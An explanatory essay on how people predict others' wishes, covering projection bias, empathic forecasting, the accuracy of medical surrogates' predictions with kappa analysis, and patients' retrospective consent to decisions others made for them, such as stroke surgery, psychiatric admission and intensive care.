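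Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch suggest that predictions may improve if the predictor is in the same state as the other person. Being in the same state removed nearly all of the average error in the counting task but hardly helped in the dancing experiment. This makes sense if people have no theory of how others feel about counting symbols but believe that others are bolder than they are. Ruth's brother might therefore know how annoying a surprise charge is and still wrongly assume that she is more relaxed about money than he is.

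People also don't project onto everyone. Van Boven and colleagues describe a study of people who read about a lost hiker either indoors or outside in a Michigan winter. Those outside were more likely to expect the hiker to suffer from cold, but not if the hiker's politics were opposed to their own. The lack of projection didn't necessarily make them more accurate, because the hiker was out in the cold, and someone who is also cold may have a better idea of what that is like.

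### When one's own preference is good evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that some projection is rational, because someone who knows nothing else about a group they belong to still knows about themselves. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) sets out this argument and tests how much projection it justifies.

Suppose Ruth's brother doesn't know what share of travellers would be glad if someone bought them a cheap ticket without asking, and considers every share from none to all equally likely. If he then learns that *k* out of *n* randomly chosen travellers would be glad, he can use Bayes's rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. The probability that the next randomly chosen traveller would be glad is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

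At first, he knows only that he would be glad himself. Both *k* and *n* are 1, so the probability is two-thirds. Suppose their sister, who would be furious, makes the same calculation with *k* = 0 and gets one-third. Their estimates differ by 33 percentage points, although both have reasoned correctly from what they know.

They then ask three other travellers, who all say they would object. Counting himself, the brother now knows of one glad traveller out of four, so his estimate falls to 33%. The sister, counting herself, knows of none out of four, so hers falls to 17%. Their estimates are now only 17 points apart. The more people they ask, the less their own preferences should matter, because each sibling's preference counts only as much as any other randomly chosen traveller's.

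Krueger and Clement found that people give their own answer more weight than another person's when they estimate how many others would agree with a statement. In one experiment, 97 students estimated how many people would agree that criticism hurt them terribly, then learned how one other person, supposedly picked at random, had answered. The two answers should have counted about equally, but in the final estimates the students' own answers made a difference of 21 points and the other person's less than 10.

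In another experiment, 222 students read about an earlier study in which researchers asked people to walk around a campus wearing a large advertising board. The students estimated what percentage of people had agreed. Those who said they would have agreed themselves gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who said they would have refused. Dawes's argument can easily justify that gap when students have no other information. Krueger and Clement then told the students to suppose that they had met 20 participants, all of whom had agreed. The gap was still 15 points, although Krueger and Clement calculated that a student's own answer should now make a difference of less than 5.

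The 20 participants were imaginary, and students may have doubted that so many people would agree to something so embarrassing. Such doubts would explain why their estimates were only 67% and 52%, when the rule gives about 95%. They don't explain as easily why students' own answers still affected their estimates so much.

Projecting their own answers onto others helped students somewhat in Krueger and Clement's remaining experiment, in which 122 students estimated how many adults would agree with each of 40 statements from a personality test. The correlation between the estimates and the true figures was only 0.07, and 0.01 once the researchers removed the influence of the students' own answers. Most people are in the majority more often than not, so their own answers are some guide to other people's. But students with unusual opinions projected as much as students with typical ones. Neither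 warning students about the bias nor showing them the true figure after each estimate reduced it.

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch describe an experiment by Engelmann and Strobel in which the bias toward projecting one's own preferences onto others disappeared when people could see what others had chosen. Engelmann and Strobel later suggested that this happened because the information was so easy to get. In an experiment by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, participants decided which options another person would have and predicted what that person would choose. They projected their own preferences even when they had information about that person's preferences.

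Dawes's argument doesn't justify what the tired predictors did in the counting experiment. How they had felt after five rounds was good evidence about fresh workers, but they relied instead on how they felt after 20. A healthy relative predicting what a very ill patient would want has less to go on, because he may never have been in the patient's state. The argument also wouldn't justify an AI assistant treating its own default choices as evidence of what Ruth would choose, since it isn't one of the travellers. Separate tests are needed to show whether AI assistants do this.

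### Whether people exaggerate other people's feelings

Predicting how someone else will feel is called empathic forecasting. Pollmann and Finkenauer (2009), in *Empathic forecasting*, found that these predictions also show impact bias. In three studies, people overestimated how strongly an event would affect the feelings of both friends and strangers, even when they had other information to go on.

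Lau, Morewedge and Cikara (2016), in *Overcorrection for Social Categorization Information Drives Impact Bias in Affective Forecasting*, asked Americans to predict how someone would feel just after that person's party won or lost the Senate in the 2014 elections. Whichever party they supported, participants exaggerated the feelings of "a Democrat" or "a Republican", but they were roughly right about "a person" whose party had won or lost.

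The forecasters may have done so well because of what the researchers asked voters and when. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Stereotypes Skew Our Predictions of Others’ Pains and Pleasures*, the researchers asked voters right after the election how they felt about the outcome. Levine and colleagues also found that people did not, on average, overestimate their own future feelings when researchers asked about the event itself immediately afterwards. Even under these favourable conditions, telling forecasters a voter's party made them exaggerate.

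In a later experiment, people forecast more accurately when they were in a hurry. Lau and colleagues take this as a sign that people first imagine how anyone would feel and then overcorrect for what they believe about the group. An agent who thinks of Ruth as "a budget traveller" could make the same mistake and expect her to be far more upset about £200 than she would be.

People also expect bad feelings to last longer in others than in themselves. *"How Long Will I Suffer?" Versus "How Long Will You Suffer?"* (Igou, 2008) attributes this to people knowing how they themselves cope with setbacks, but not how others do. According to *Responsibility Amplifies Empathic Forecasts* (Gonzalez, Jung and Critcher), Igou found that people expected to be as upset as someone else about failing a driving test, but to be coping much better than that person four days later.

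The difference is sometimes reversed. People who imagined having a major disability expected to fare worse than other people would, as Walsh and Ayton's participants did with kidney disease. One possible reason is that people have practice at getting over failed tests, but no idea how they would cope with a disability. Motivation may also play a part. Across six studies, *Forecasting the duration of emotions* (2019) found that people expected their own good feelings to outlast their bad ones, but predicted a smaller gap for other people. If this is wishful thinking, an agent may be free of it when he predicts for someone else. This doesn't make him more accurate overall, because he also knows less about how that person copes.

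People's predictions can also change when they are the ones acting. Gonzalez and colleagues asked participants to predict how someone would react to a pleasant or unpleasant video. Participants predicted a stronger reaction if they were going to choose the video themselves than if a computer would pick it at random. The choosers' own reactions to the videos were also stronger, which statistically accounted for the difference in predictions. In another study, participants considered how to split $10 with someone. They thought the size of the share would affect the recipient's feelings more if they had decided on it themselves than if another person or a computer had. If agents generally do this, Ruth's brother will expect her to be more upset about a ticket he bought than about the same ticket bought by a travel agent, so he might wake her up over something she would hardly mind.

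Some of the exaggeration in people's forecasts may come from misjudging how the other person feels now. In studies with 2,866 people, Genzer and colleagues (2025) found that participants rated others' current emotions, especially negative ones, as more intense than those others rated their own. Both romantic partners and strangers did this. An agent who bases a forecast on how upset Ruth seems today may therefore start from too high an estimate.

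Pollmann and Finkenauer also found that people's predictions of how someone else would feel matched that person's own prediction better than her later feelings. Suppose Ruth's brother predicts that she would be miserable for weeks about an unused ticket, and she agrees. Her answer isn't strong confirmation, because they may share an exaggerated idea of how losing £200 feels. To find out whether he was right, he would have to ask her again a few weeks after she lost the money.

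## How well medical surrogates match patients' stated choices

Close relatives should predict better than the strangers in most of those experiments, because they have known the person for years. Medical researchers have tested this by comparing surrogates' predictions with patients' own answers in thousands of patient-surrogate pairs.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 19,526 paired answers from 16 studies comparing surrogates' predictions with patients' stated choices, and found that surrogates were correct 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and accuracy was no higher among those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

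An accuracy of 68% is better than the roughly 50% a surrogate would get by tossing a coin, but it may be worse than always predicting the most common answer, because patients' answers are often lopsided. If nine in ten patients would refuse a treatment, someone who always predicts refusal will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the patient.

### Why 87% agreement can mean very little

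Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in a study also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 emergency department patients at the University of Michigan Hospital, none of whom had come in with a stroke. Each patient and the companion they named as surrogate separately imagined having a stroke and chose between a clot-dissolving drug and a procedure to remove the clot.

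| | Patient wanted the procedure | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate said yes | 2 | 9 |
| Surrogate said no | 17 | 172 |

The answers matched in 174 of 200 pairs, or 87%. Surrogates said yes in 11 pairs (5.5%) and no in 189, while patients said yes in 9.5%. If the surrogates had given the same number of yes and no answers but known nothing about the patients, both would be expected to say yes in 0.055 × 0.095, or 0.5%, of pairs and no in 0.945 × 0.905, or 85.5%. Chance alone would therefore produce 86.0% agreement.

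Kappa is a statistic that measures how far the actual agreement gets from chance (0) towards perfection (1):

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.870 − 0.860) / (1 − 0.860) ≈ 0.07

The surrogates matched about two more patients than expected by chance. Nineteen patients wanted the procedure, but only two of their surrogates said so. Answering "no" for every patient would have matched 181 patients (90.5%), more than the surrogates did.

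Bryant and colleagues think kappa understates agreement here because it comes out low whenever nearly everyone gives the same answer, a problem known as the kappa paradox. They prefer Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less agreement by chance when answers are this lopsided, and they report an AC1 of 0.87 for clot removal (their counts give about 0.85). But a surrogate who always said no would score 0.90 on AC1, higher than the real surrogates, and 0 on kappa. AC1 is reasonable for estimating how often patients and families would disagree, but kappa is more useful for finding out whether a surrogate knows anything about the particular patient, as substituted judgment requires. The kappa of 0.07 is a rough estimate, though, because only 19 patients wanted the procedure.

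The pairs also considered three other choices. One was between the clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. The other two were between the drug and joining a trial of an experimental treatment. One trial was standard, with an even chance of getting either treatment, and the other was adaptive, with the odds shifting towards whichever treatment was working better.

| Choice | Surrogates matched the patient | Always giving patients' most common answer | Kappa |
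|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Clot removal or drug | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| Standard trial or drug | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| Adaptive trial or drug | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

Giving the same answer for every patient was more accurate than the surrogates in every comparison. Only the adaptive trial divided patients fairly evenly, and there the surrogates did no better than a coin toss. They were largely unaware of this, rating their certainty that the patient had made the same choice at an average of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 8.4 for the drug or no treatment.

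*Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices* (Smucker, Houts and colleagues, 2000) found that the most common preference among patients predicted individual patients' choices as well as their own surrogates did. The comparison is slightly unfair to the surrogates, because nobody knew the most common preference until the patients had answered, but a hospital could find it out in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues later got the same result with a simple rule drawn from opinion surveys, which was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates. Patient preference predictors likewise use other people's preferences to predict a patient's choice.

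Another weakness of the stroke study is that Bryant and colleagues read patients and surrogates the same scenarios in the same words, so some surrogates may have said what they would want for themselves.

In *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?*, Moorman, Hauser and Carr (2007) asked a clearer version of the question and surveyed far more people. They used data on 2,750 married couples from a long-running survey of people who had left Wisconsin high schools in 1957. One spouse in each couple predicted whether the other would want to continue or stop all life-prolonging treatment if seriously ill with very little chance of survival. The ill spouse was in severe, constant pain in one scenario, and in the other had little pain but limited ability to speak, walk or recognise people.

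The predictions were right 74.1% of the time for pain, compared with 68.8% expected by chance, and 87.0% of the time for cognitive impairment, compared with 85.5% by chance. These figures give kappas of about 0.17 and 0.10. Again, always predicting that the spouse wanted to stop treatment would have been more accurate, because 79.9% of the spouses wanted to stop in the pain scenario and 92.5% in the cognitive impairment scenario.

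The predictors expected 80.2% of their spouses to want to stop treatment if they were in pain, which nearly matched the share who said they would. They were much worse at identifying which spouses would want to continue despite the pain. The published percentages suggest that they identified only about a third of them, when guessing at the same rate would have identified a fifth. Knowing their spouse therefore seems to have made their predictions only slightly better than knowing what people in general want.

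### Which choices surrogates get wrong

Surrogates are most accurate in familiar or extreme situations. Shalowitz and colleagues think the scenarios in which surrogates reached 78% accuracy were easier because many were about the patient's current health, or about things most people have heard of, such as coma and resuscitation. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review that found surrogates were more accurate when the scenario was extreme, when researchers made them choose, or when researchers told them to use substituted judgment.

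Surrogates predict patients' choices less accurately when the risk is survival with a disability than when it is death. People mostly agree that death is bad but differ about how bad it would be to be bedbound. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, a dozen couples gave the lowest chance of recovery at which they would accept a burdensome treatment, for themselves and for each other. Surrogates' answers were about 15 percentage points further from their partners' when failure meant being left bedbound or unaware than when it meant death.

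Research on dementia shows a similar but less consistent pattern. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 papers, most of which tested how well surrogates predicted patients' choices. Median accuracy was 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. In a 2017 study in the review, surrogates were right 71% of the time about severe dementia but only 36% of the time about a stroke, and they did worse when they and the patient rated quality of life differently. This suggests that surrogates sometimes know what the patient values but imagine life after a stroke differently than the patient does.

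In a Swiss survey that looked beyond medical treatment, *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) asked 667 people aged 50 and over what would matter to their partners in the last six months of life, and compared the answers with the partners' own. Depending on the question, 35% to 81% matched their partner's answer exactly. When asked about choosing where to die, 42% judged it important to their partner when the partner did not, or the reverse.

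The best result, 81%, was for whether the partner would refuse life-prolonging treatment if there was little hope of regaining capacity. But about 95% of the people surveyed said they would refuse it, so the respondents would have done better by assuming that everybody would. (Some lost marks by admitting that they had no idea, which is a more useful answer than a confident mistake.)

More than 80% of respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who felt they knew their partner's treatment preferences very well averaged about half a question more right out of three than those who felt they didn't. Confidence was still a poor basis for acting without checking, and the scores may be too high if some couples filled in the questionnaire together.

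The direction of surrogates' errors varies between studies. *A mixed methods investigation* reports that earlier research found surrogates tend to predict that patients will want treatment, which makes them more accurate about patients who do. In the stroke study, by contrast, surrogates turned down clot removal and both trials more often than the patients did. The Wisconsin spouses showed almost no bias in either direction on average. A doctor therefore can't correct a surrogate's prediction by assuming that families always overestimate how much treatment the patient wants.

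### The surrogate's own wishes

The projection found in laboratory experiments also appears in families. Moorman and colleagues used people's answers to both scenarios to estimate their underlying preferences. Predictors' own preferences correlated at 0.85 with their answers about themselves and at 0.74 with their answers about their spouses. Husbands and wives projected equally, and people whose spouses were seriously ill projected as much as others.

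Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, examined surrogates' wrong predictions. They used data on seriously ill hospital patients, whose surrogates had also said what they wanted for the patient. Of the 144 surrogates who were wrong about whether the patient wanted resuscitation, 62.5% had predicted what they wanted for the patient. The same was true of 88.4% of the 294 surrogates who were wrong about whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain.

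This is good evidence that surrogates' mistaken predictions tend to match their own wishes for the patient, but the wishes may cause the predictions or the predictions may cause the wishes. A daughter who wrongly believes that her father would hate to be resuscitated may oppose resuscitation for that reason. Her prediction would then match her wish for him even though she hadn't projected that wish onto him. The analysis also leaves out surrogates who were right, so it can't show whether surrogates would predict better if they ignored their own wishes.

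In 2001, Fagerlin and colleagues found that surrogates' predictions resembled their own treatment preferences more closely than the patients', and that most errors came from projection. But surrogates who predicted what they would want themselves were right more often than those who predicted the opposite.

Couples often want the same thing. In the Wisconsin survey, 70.8% of couples shared a preference in the pain scenario and 87.1% in the cognitive impairment scenario. Predictors who gave their own answers would have been right roughly that often. They were actually right 74.1% and 87.0% of the time, so whatever else they knew about their spouses improved their accuracy by about three percentage points in the pain scenario and not at all in the cognitive impairment scenario.

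A surrogate with no better information should therefore start from her own preference. But she may wrongly rely on it even when she knows more about what the patient wants. If a man has always wanted doctors to try everything and his wife wouldn't want that for herself, she will serve him badly by deciding from her own preference. Assuming that he wants what most patients choose would also be wrong for a patient like him.

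### Whether it helps to ask the patient first

*Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto and colleagues, 2001) tested whether surrogates match patients' choices better when patients tell them what they want. The randomized trial included 401 outpatients aged 65 or older and the surrogates they had chosen, mostly spouses and children.

Surrogates in the control group had no help when they predicted the patient's preferences about four life-sustaining treatments in nine illnesses. Surrogates in the other four groups first read an advance directive the patient had completed. The directive covered specific scenarios in two of these groups and the patient's general values in the other two. One group of each kind also discussed the directive with the patient.

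None of this made surrogates significantly more accurate about any illness or treatment, even though some of them had just read the patient's instructions. If the patient had not completed a directive before the study, discussion did make pairs more comfortable and made them feel that the surrogate understood the patient better.

Some other studies are more encouraging. In research from 1998 that Clayton and colleagues review, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had talked to the surrogate in detail about end-of-life care. But nobody assigned those pairs to talk, and people who discuss death in detail may already know each other better. (In the same study, surrogates who had experience with life-sustaining treatments were less accurate, so experience may encourage people to trust their own views.)

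The trial tested particular directives and discussions, so it doesn't show that every conversation is useless. Moorman and colleagues mention one discussion programme that worked. A health care provider led it, and the patients were about to have major surgery, so they had something definite to talk about.

Showing people the illness may also help surrogates predict more accurately. In a 2009 experiment included in the dementia review, all the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. The experiment had only 14 patient-surrogate pairs, so the exact percentages mean little. But the idea is sensible, because a surrogate can remember a conversation perfectly and still picture the illness wrongly.

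In a study by Batteux and colleagues, people who had discussed end-of-life decisions with their partners felt they knew more about their partners' wishes, and people who felt they knew more were more confident that they had decided correctly. But they were no more likely to make the decision they predicted their partners would make.

### Patients who change their minds

Surrogates have difficulty partly because patients' own preferences change. Moorman and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Ditto's group in which a quarter of the participants changed their preferences about life-sustaining treatment within two years. Some who gave the same answer at the start and after two years had given a different one after the first year.

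If a quarter of patients give a different answer to a yes-or-no question two years later, surrogates who perfectly remember the first answer will be right only 75% of the time. Such changes don't explain why surrogates do badly when both people answer at about the same time, as they did in the stroke study and the Wisconsin survey. But survey answers also contain noise even when preferences haven't changed. Moorman and colleagues estimate that people's underlying preferences explained only 67% to 73% of the variation in what they said they wanted for themselves, so some of the surrogates' apparent mistakes were due to noise in the patients' answers.

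The measured rate at which people change their treatment preferences depends on what researchers ask. *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) tracked 5,646 older Americans who had said whether their living wills asked for limits on treatment. Over eight years, 700, or about 12%, changed their preference. People probably revise a legal document less readily than an answer to an interviewer, so the 12% figure may understate how many had second thoughts.

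Patients' broad priorities may be steadier than their treatment choices. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, researchers followed frail older people for six months after an acute illness and asked them to rate the importance of six goals. Most of them consistently thought it important to be comfortable, stay independent, have a better quality of life, support those close to them and stay out of hospital. Fewer than half rated extending life as important at any point.

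These findings are compatible because a person's goals can stay the same while the treatment that serves those goals changes. A woman who wants above all to stay independent might accept a breathing machine at 70, when she would probably recover, and refuse it at 85. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which patients' preferences shifted considerably with their symptoms, emotional state and families' influence.

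Moorman and colleagues say that older people tend to care less about living longer and more about quality of life as they become sicker. A surrogate who relies on a conversation from when the patient was well may therefore accept more treatment than the patient would now want. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (2025) found that most research on such changes involved white people living at home in North America or Europe, so the pattern may not hold for other groups.

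### Knowing what a patient wants and doing something else

Accurate predictions help a patient only if the surrogate acts on them. Batteux and colleagues measured how far people's decisions for their partners differed from their predictions of what the partners would choose. They asked about treatments whose chance of success ranged from 10% to 90%. Failure would leave the person bedbound or unaware, and refusing treatment meant death. When participants decided for their partners, they accepted a chance of success almost five percentage points lower than they had predicted the partner would. If a man thought his wife would refuse treatment with less than a 40% chance of success, he would typically accept it for her at 35%.

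On average, surrogates' choices differ slightly from patients' stated choices. In the interviews in *A mixed methods investigation*, surrogates explained that they wanted to give their partners a better chance of living. The gap therefore doesn't come from mispredicting what their partners want, and better information about those wishes wouldn't close it.

Others reject the standard altogether. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five of 26 experienced surrogates said they would not use a computer's estimate of what the patient wanted, because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

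Some patients would approve of a surrogate's decision even if it differed from their own stated choice. Moorman and colleagues note that people sometimes appoint a surrogate because they would prefer not to make the decision themselves. If such a patient says she would refuse a feeding tube and her husband accepts one, researchers using the paired design count his answer as wrong, although he may be doing what she asked of him. To know whether he has gone too far, they would also have to ask how much freedom she meant to give him, which the standard scenarios don't do.

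Hospitals can also depart from wishes that patients have stated themselves. A study described in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a 2026 review, compared what patients had said they wanted at the end of life with the orders in their medical records. The two agreed in only 30.2% of cases.

### Guilt and doubt

In *Systematic Review: The Effect on Surrogates of Making Treatment Decisions for Others*, Wendler and Rid (2011) reviewed research on how surrogates' decisions affect the surrogates themselves. According to HealthDay, a medical news service, they found that at least a third of surrogates suffered emotionally, typically for months and sometimes for years. Surrogates most often reported stress, guilt about their decisions and doubt about whether they had decided correctly. Some also reported benefits, such as satisfaction at having supported the patient.

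Surrogates can feel regret even in the psychologists' narrow sense because they made the decision themselves, unlike Ruth, who didn't make the purchase. But their guilt is a poor guide to whether they were right. A son who correctly refuses a breathing machine for his father may doubt himself for years, while a daughter who misjudged her mother's wishes may feel at peace because she and her mother once talked about them.

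Wendler and Rid report that knowing what the patient wanted often reduced the burden on surrogates. That is a good reason for families to discuss the patient's wishes, even if doing so doesn't improve their predictions. But in the directive trial, surrogates felt more comfortable without becoming more accurate, so a hospital that judged these discussions by how surrogates felt afterwards might wrongly conclude that the discussions had improved accuracy.

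Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates predict less accurately in real emergencies, when they are frightened or grieving and have to absorb medical facts quickly. The surrogates in the paired studies made their predictions without these pressures.

Even a perfect score would show only that a surrogate can match what a patient says about an illness the patient hasn't had. In the stroke study, seventeen patients wanted the clot removed but had surrogates who said no, and Bryant and colleagues counted all seventeen as disagreements. Because the strokes were imaginary, the study can't show whether each patient would have recovered on the drug and been glad to avoid the procedure, or been left disabled and furious.

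## Follow-up of people for whom others decided

Some researchers have later asked people what they think of a serious decision that someone else made for them. These answers are the closest thing in medicine to a measure of later endorsement. Most of these studies concern surgery after a severe stroke, involuntary admission to a psychiatric hospital, or intensive care.

### Surgery after a severe stroke

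When a stroke destroys much of one side of the brain, the tissue swells inside the skull, and the pressure usually kills the patient within a week. In a decompressive hemicraniectomy, surgeons temporarily remove a large part of the skull to make room for the swelling. The operation saves lives but doesn't repair the brain, so many survivors are severely disabled. Few patients are able to decide whether they want it.

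*Hemicraniectomy in Older Patients with Extensive Middle-Cerebral-Artery Stroke* (Jüttler, Unterberg and colleagues, 2014) reports DESTINY II, a German trial in patients aged 61 to 82. The researchers randomly assigned 49 patients to hemicraniectomy and 63 to intensive care alone. Only 12 of the 112 consented for themselves.

A year later, 27 patients in the surgery group and 15 in the other group were known to be alive. Most needed help with most bodily needs. The researchers asked them whether, in retrospect, they consented to the treatment they had received, or asked a caregiver if the patient couldn't understand the question. The answer was yes for 63% of survivors in the surgery group and 53% in the other.

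Language or cognitive problems prevented 25 of the 42 survivors from answering adequately, leaving 11 in the surgery group and 6 in the other who could answer for themselves. The percentages match consent from 17 of 27 survivors in the surgery group and 8 of 15 in the other, so at least six of the surgery group's 17 consents seem to have come from caregivers.

The gap between 63% and 53% is weak evidence about whether surgery was the better choice. Patients judged the treatment they had received without knowing how the other would have turned out. Surgery also kept alive some people who would otherwise have died, so the two groups of survivors weren't alike. The researchers assigned treatment at random, so a fairer comparison covers everyone whose fate was known, including those who died.

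| After one year | Surgery (47 patients) | Intensive care alone (62 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Alive, with retrospective consent | 36% | 13% |
| Alive, without it | 21% | 11% |
| Dead | 43% | 76% |

For every 100 patients, surgery led to about 33 fewer deaths, 23 more survivors with retrospective consent and 10 more without it. Whether that is a good result depends on how bad it is to save someone who would rather have died, compared with letting someone die who would have been glad to live. The numbers are small, and some survivors counted as without consent may have had nobody who could answer for them.

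Studies of younger patients report somewhat higher approval. Rahme, Zuccarello and colleagues (2012), in *Decompressive hemicraniectomy for malignant middle cerebral artery territory infarction*, reviewed 16 papers on patients with an average age of 50. Of the 209 patients and caregivers interviewed, 77% were satisfied and would consent again, although 56% of the survivors screened for depression had it. But Robertson, Dasenbrock and Gormley (2016), in *Decompressive Hemicraniectomy for Stroke in Older Adults*, describe a series of 79 patients at one German hospital in which older patients approved more. Of those over 60, 82% consented in retrospect and none declined, while 63% of the younger patients consented and 29% declined, even though they had recovered better physically. Perhaps the younger patients approved less because they lost careers and active lives that the older patients had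 already partly given up.

A larger study had much bleaker results. In *Retrospective agreement and consent to neurocritical care is influenced by functional outcome*, Kiphuth, Köhrmann and colleagues (2010) followed 704 patients from a German neurological intensive-care unit, most of whom had had a stroke or a brain haemorrhage. A year later, the researchers asked the patients whether they would consent to the emergency treatment again, given how things had turned out.

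| Condition after one year | Number of patients | Would consent again | Patient answered in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant disability | 155 | 94% | 100% |
| Mild to moderate disability | 96 | 76% | 83% |
| Severe disability | 161 | 19% | 37% |
| Dead | 292 | 38% (relatives' view) | 0% |

Relatives answered for most of the severely disabled patients, so the 19% largely reflects the relatives' opinions. Still, 59 patients answered for themselves, and only 30 of the 161 answers were yes, so even if all 30 came from patients, only about half of those 59 would have consented again.

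This is hard to reconcile with DESTINY II, in which nearly all the survivors were severely disabled by the same definition. Wording may explain part of the difference, because Kiphuth and colleagues told people in their question to take the outcome into account. Selection may explain more. Families who enter a relative in a trial of life-saving surgery have already shown some willingness to accept disability, whereas Kiphuth and colleagues followed nearly everyone the unit had treated. In Kiphuth's study, 11 of the 14 patients who had a hemicraniectomy consented in retrospect.

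Kiphuth and colleagues also asked whether people were satisfied with the hospital staff, the explanations and the way decisions were made. Satisfaction was above 90% and hardly varied with disability. Only 51% would have consented again, so a hospital that relied on satisfaction surveys would have missed almost all of the disagreement.

Patients who can answer for themselves may also be more approving than proxies, who answer for patients who can't. In *Spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage*, a study of surgery for bleeding in the brain, all 27 patients who answered for themselves approved of the operation afterwards, compared with 25 of the 31 proxies. But proxies usually answer for the patients who have recovered least, so the difference doesn't show that they misjudged those patients.

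### Involuntary admission to psychiatric hospital

Many psychiatric patients object strongly to being admitted, whereas stroke patients usually have no opinion when doctors decide to operate. The law lets doctors override these objections partly on the assumption that acute illness prevents patients from recognising that they need care. If that is right, many of them should agree with the decision once they have recovered.

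Researchers asked patients in 11 European countries, one month and three months after admission, whether they now thought the admission had been right or wrong, on a scale from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). After one month, 55% gave a score above 5, and after three months 63% did. The three-month figure ranged from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one, and differences in diagnosis, symptoms and background did not explain the variation. The researchers counted a neutral 5 as disapproval. At three months 11% of patients gave that score, so only about a quarter leaned towards "wrong".

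Approval may decline over time. In a study of 22 English hospitals, only 40% of patients thought a year after their admission that it had been justified. This doesn't show that people changed their minds between three months and a year, because the European study followed different patients, and approval at its English site was already below average.

The English researchers identified 1,570 eligible patients, interviewed 778 soon after admission and reached 396 of them a year later. About 158 of those approved of their admission, or 10% of everyone eligible. If everyone the researchers didn't reach had also approved, the figure would be 85%. The true figure is presumably well inside that range, but patients who were angry about their admission may have been less willing to talk to researchers.

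Patients' later approval of their admission also varied with how the hospital had treated them. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* covers 1,353 patients in ten of the European countries. Three months after admission, 57.7% of the patients whom staff had forcibly medicated approved of the admission, compared with 64.6% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for other characteristics, but staff may have used force on the patients who already objected most. Seclusion and physical restraint had no clear association with approval.

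In the English study, patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to think a year later that the admission had been justified. Each extra point of satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale was associated with 27% higher odds of this view. An early reaction is therefore some guide to later endorsement, even in people who are acutely ill.

A single score can also hide mixed feelings, since a patient can accept that doctors were right to admit her and still resent how they did it. In *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders*, a set of interviews with patients, most participants viewed inpatient treatment negatively, whether voluntary or not, but many acknowledged that they had needed it, particularly to restore their nutrition.

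### Survivors of intensive care

People who survive intensive care often say they would have it again even when it has left them worse off. Norwegian researchers asked 68 older patients or their relatives about life a year after treatment on a ventilator (*Long-term frailty trajectory in older ICU survivors requiring mechanical ventilation*). Half reported a worse quality of life than before the illness, but only 13 (19%) would not want the treatment again. So at least 21 reported a decline but did not reject the treatment.

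*Quality of life in the over-80-year-old medical patient following intensive care* reports even higher approval. Of 25 former patients, 24 thought that intensive care had been in their best interest, and 21 would want it again if they needed it, compared with 15 of 27 people in a comparison group who would want it. The two questions differ, since someone can be glad that doctors treated her at 81 and not want to go through it again at 84.

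The 25 came from a group of 261 patients whom doctors had admitted, of whom 148 left hospital alive and 81 were still living when the study began. The researchers sent questionnaires to 49 and got 27 back. The 21 people who would accept intensive care again were 84% of the 25 who answered the question and 8% of those admitted. Neither percentage measures how often admission was the right decision, because the first leaves out everyone who died and the second counts them all as people who would have objected.

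Treatment can look better than it was when only survivors can be asked about it. *Quality of life in patients aged 80 or over after ICU discharge* followed 106 patients, of whom 73 died within a year. Another seven declined or could not be reached, and three could not rate their lives because of dementia. The remaining 23 rated their psychological health higher than people of the same age and sex in the general population. This is probably because the frailest and unhappiest patients had died or did not take part, rather than because intensive care improved the survivors' spirits. Two of the patients who declined did so because they were unhappy with the hospital.

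What people experience in intensive care can also make them reluctant to return. Former patients interviewed for *Intensive care decision‐making, survival and dying well* praised the staff, and many had felt safer there than anywhere else in the hospital. But they remembered delirium and the trauma of depending on others for everything, and they differed on whether they would accept intensive care again.

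### How healthy people picture illness

Many people with serious disabilities rate their lives more highly than outsiders expect, which is called the disability paradox. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* traces the term to a 1999 study by Albrecht and Devlieger, in which 54.3% of people with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent.

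Clinicians seem to share the outsiders' view. Robertson and colleagues cite a survey of 1,860 physicians who treat stroke patients, in which only 38% considered it acceptable for a patient to be left unable to walk, or attend to bodily needs, without help. *Ethical considerations when performing life saving but non restorative neurosurgical intervention* (Honeybul and Ho, 2016) reports a survey of 773 Australian healthcare workers about hemicraniectomy. Just over half would have consented to it to save life, but fewer than one in ten considered survival with severe disability acceptable. These surveys asked about outcomes in the abstract, so their figures aren't directly comparable with patients' retrospective consent.

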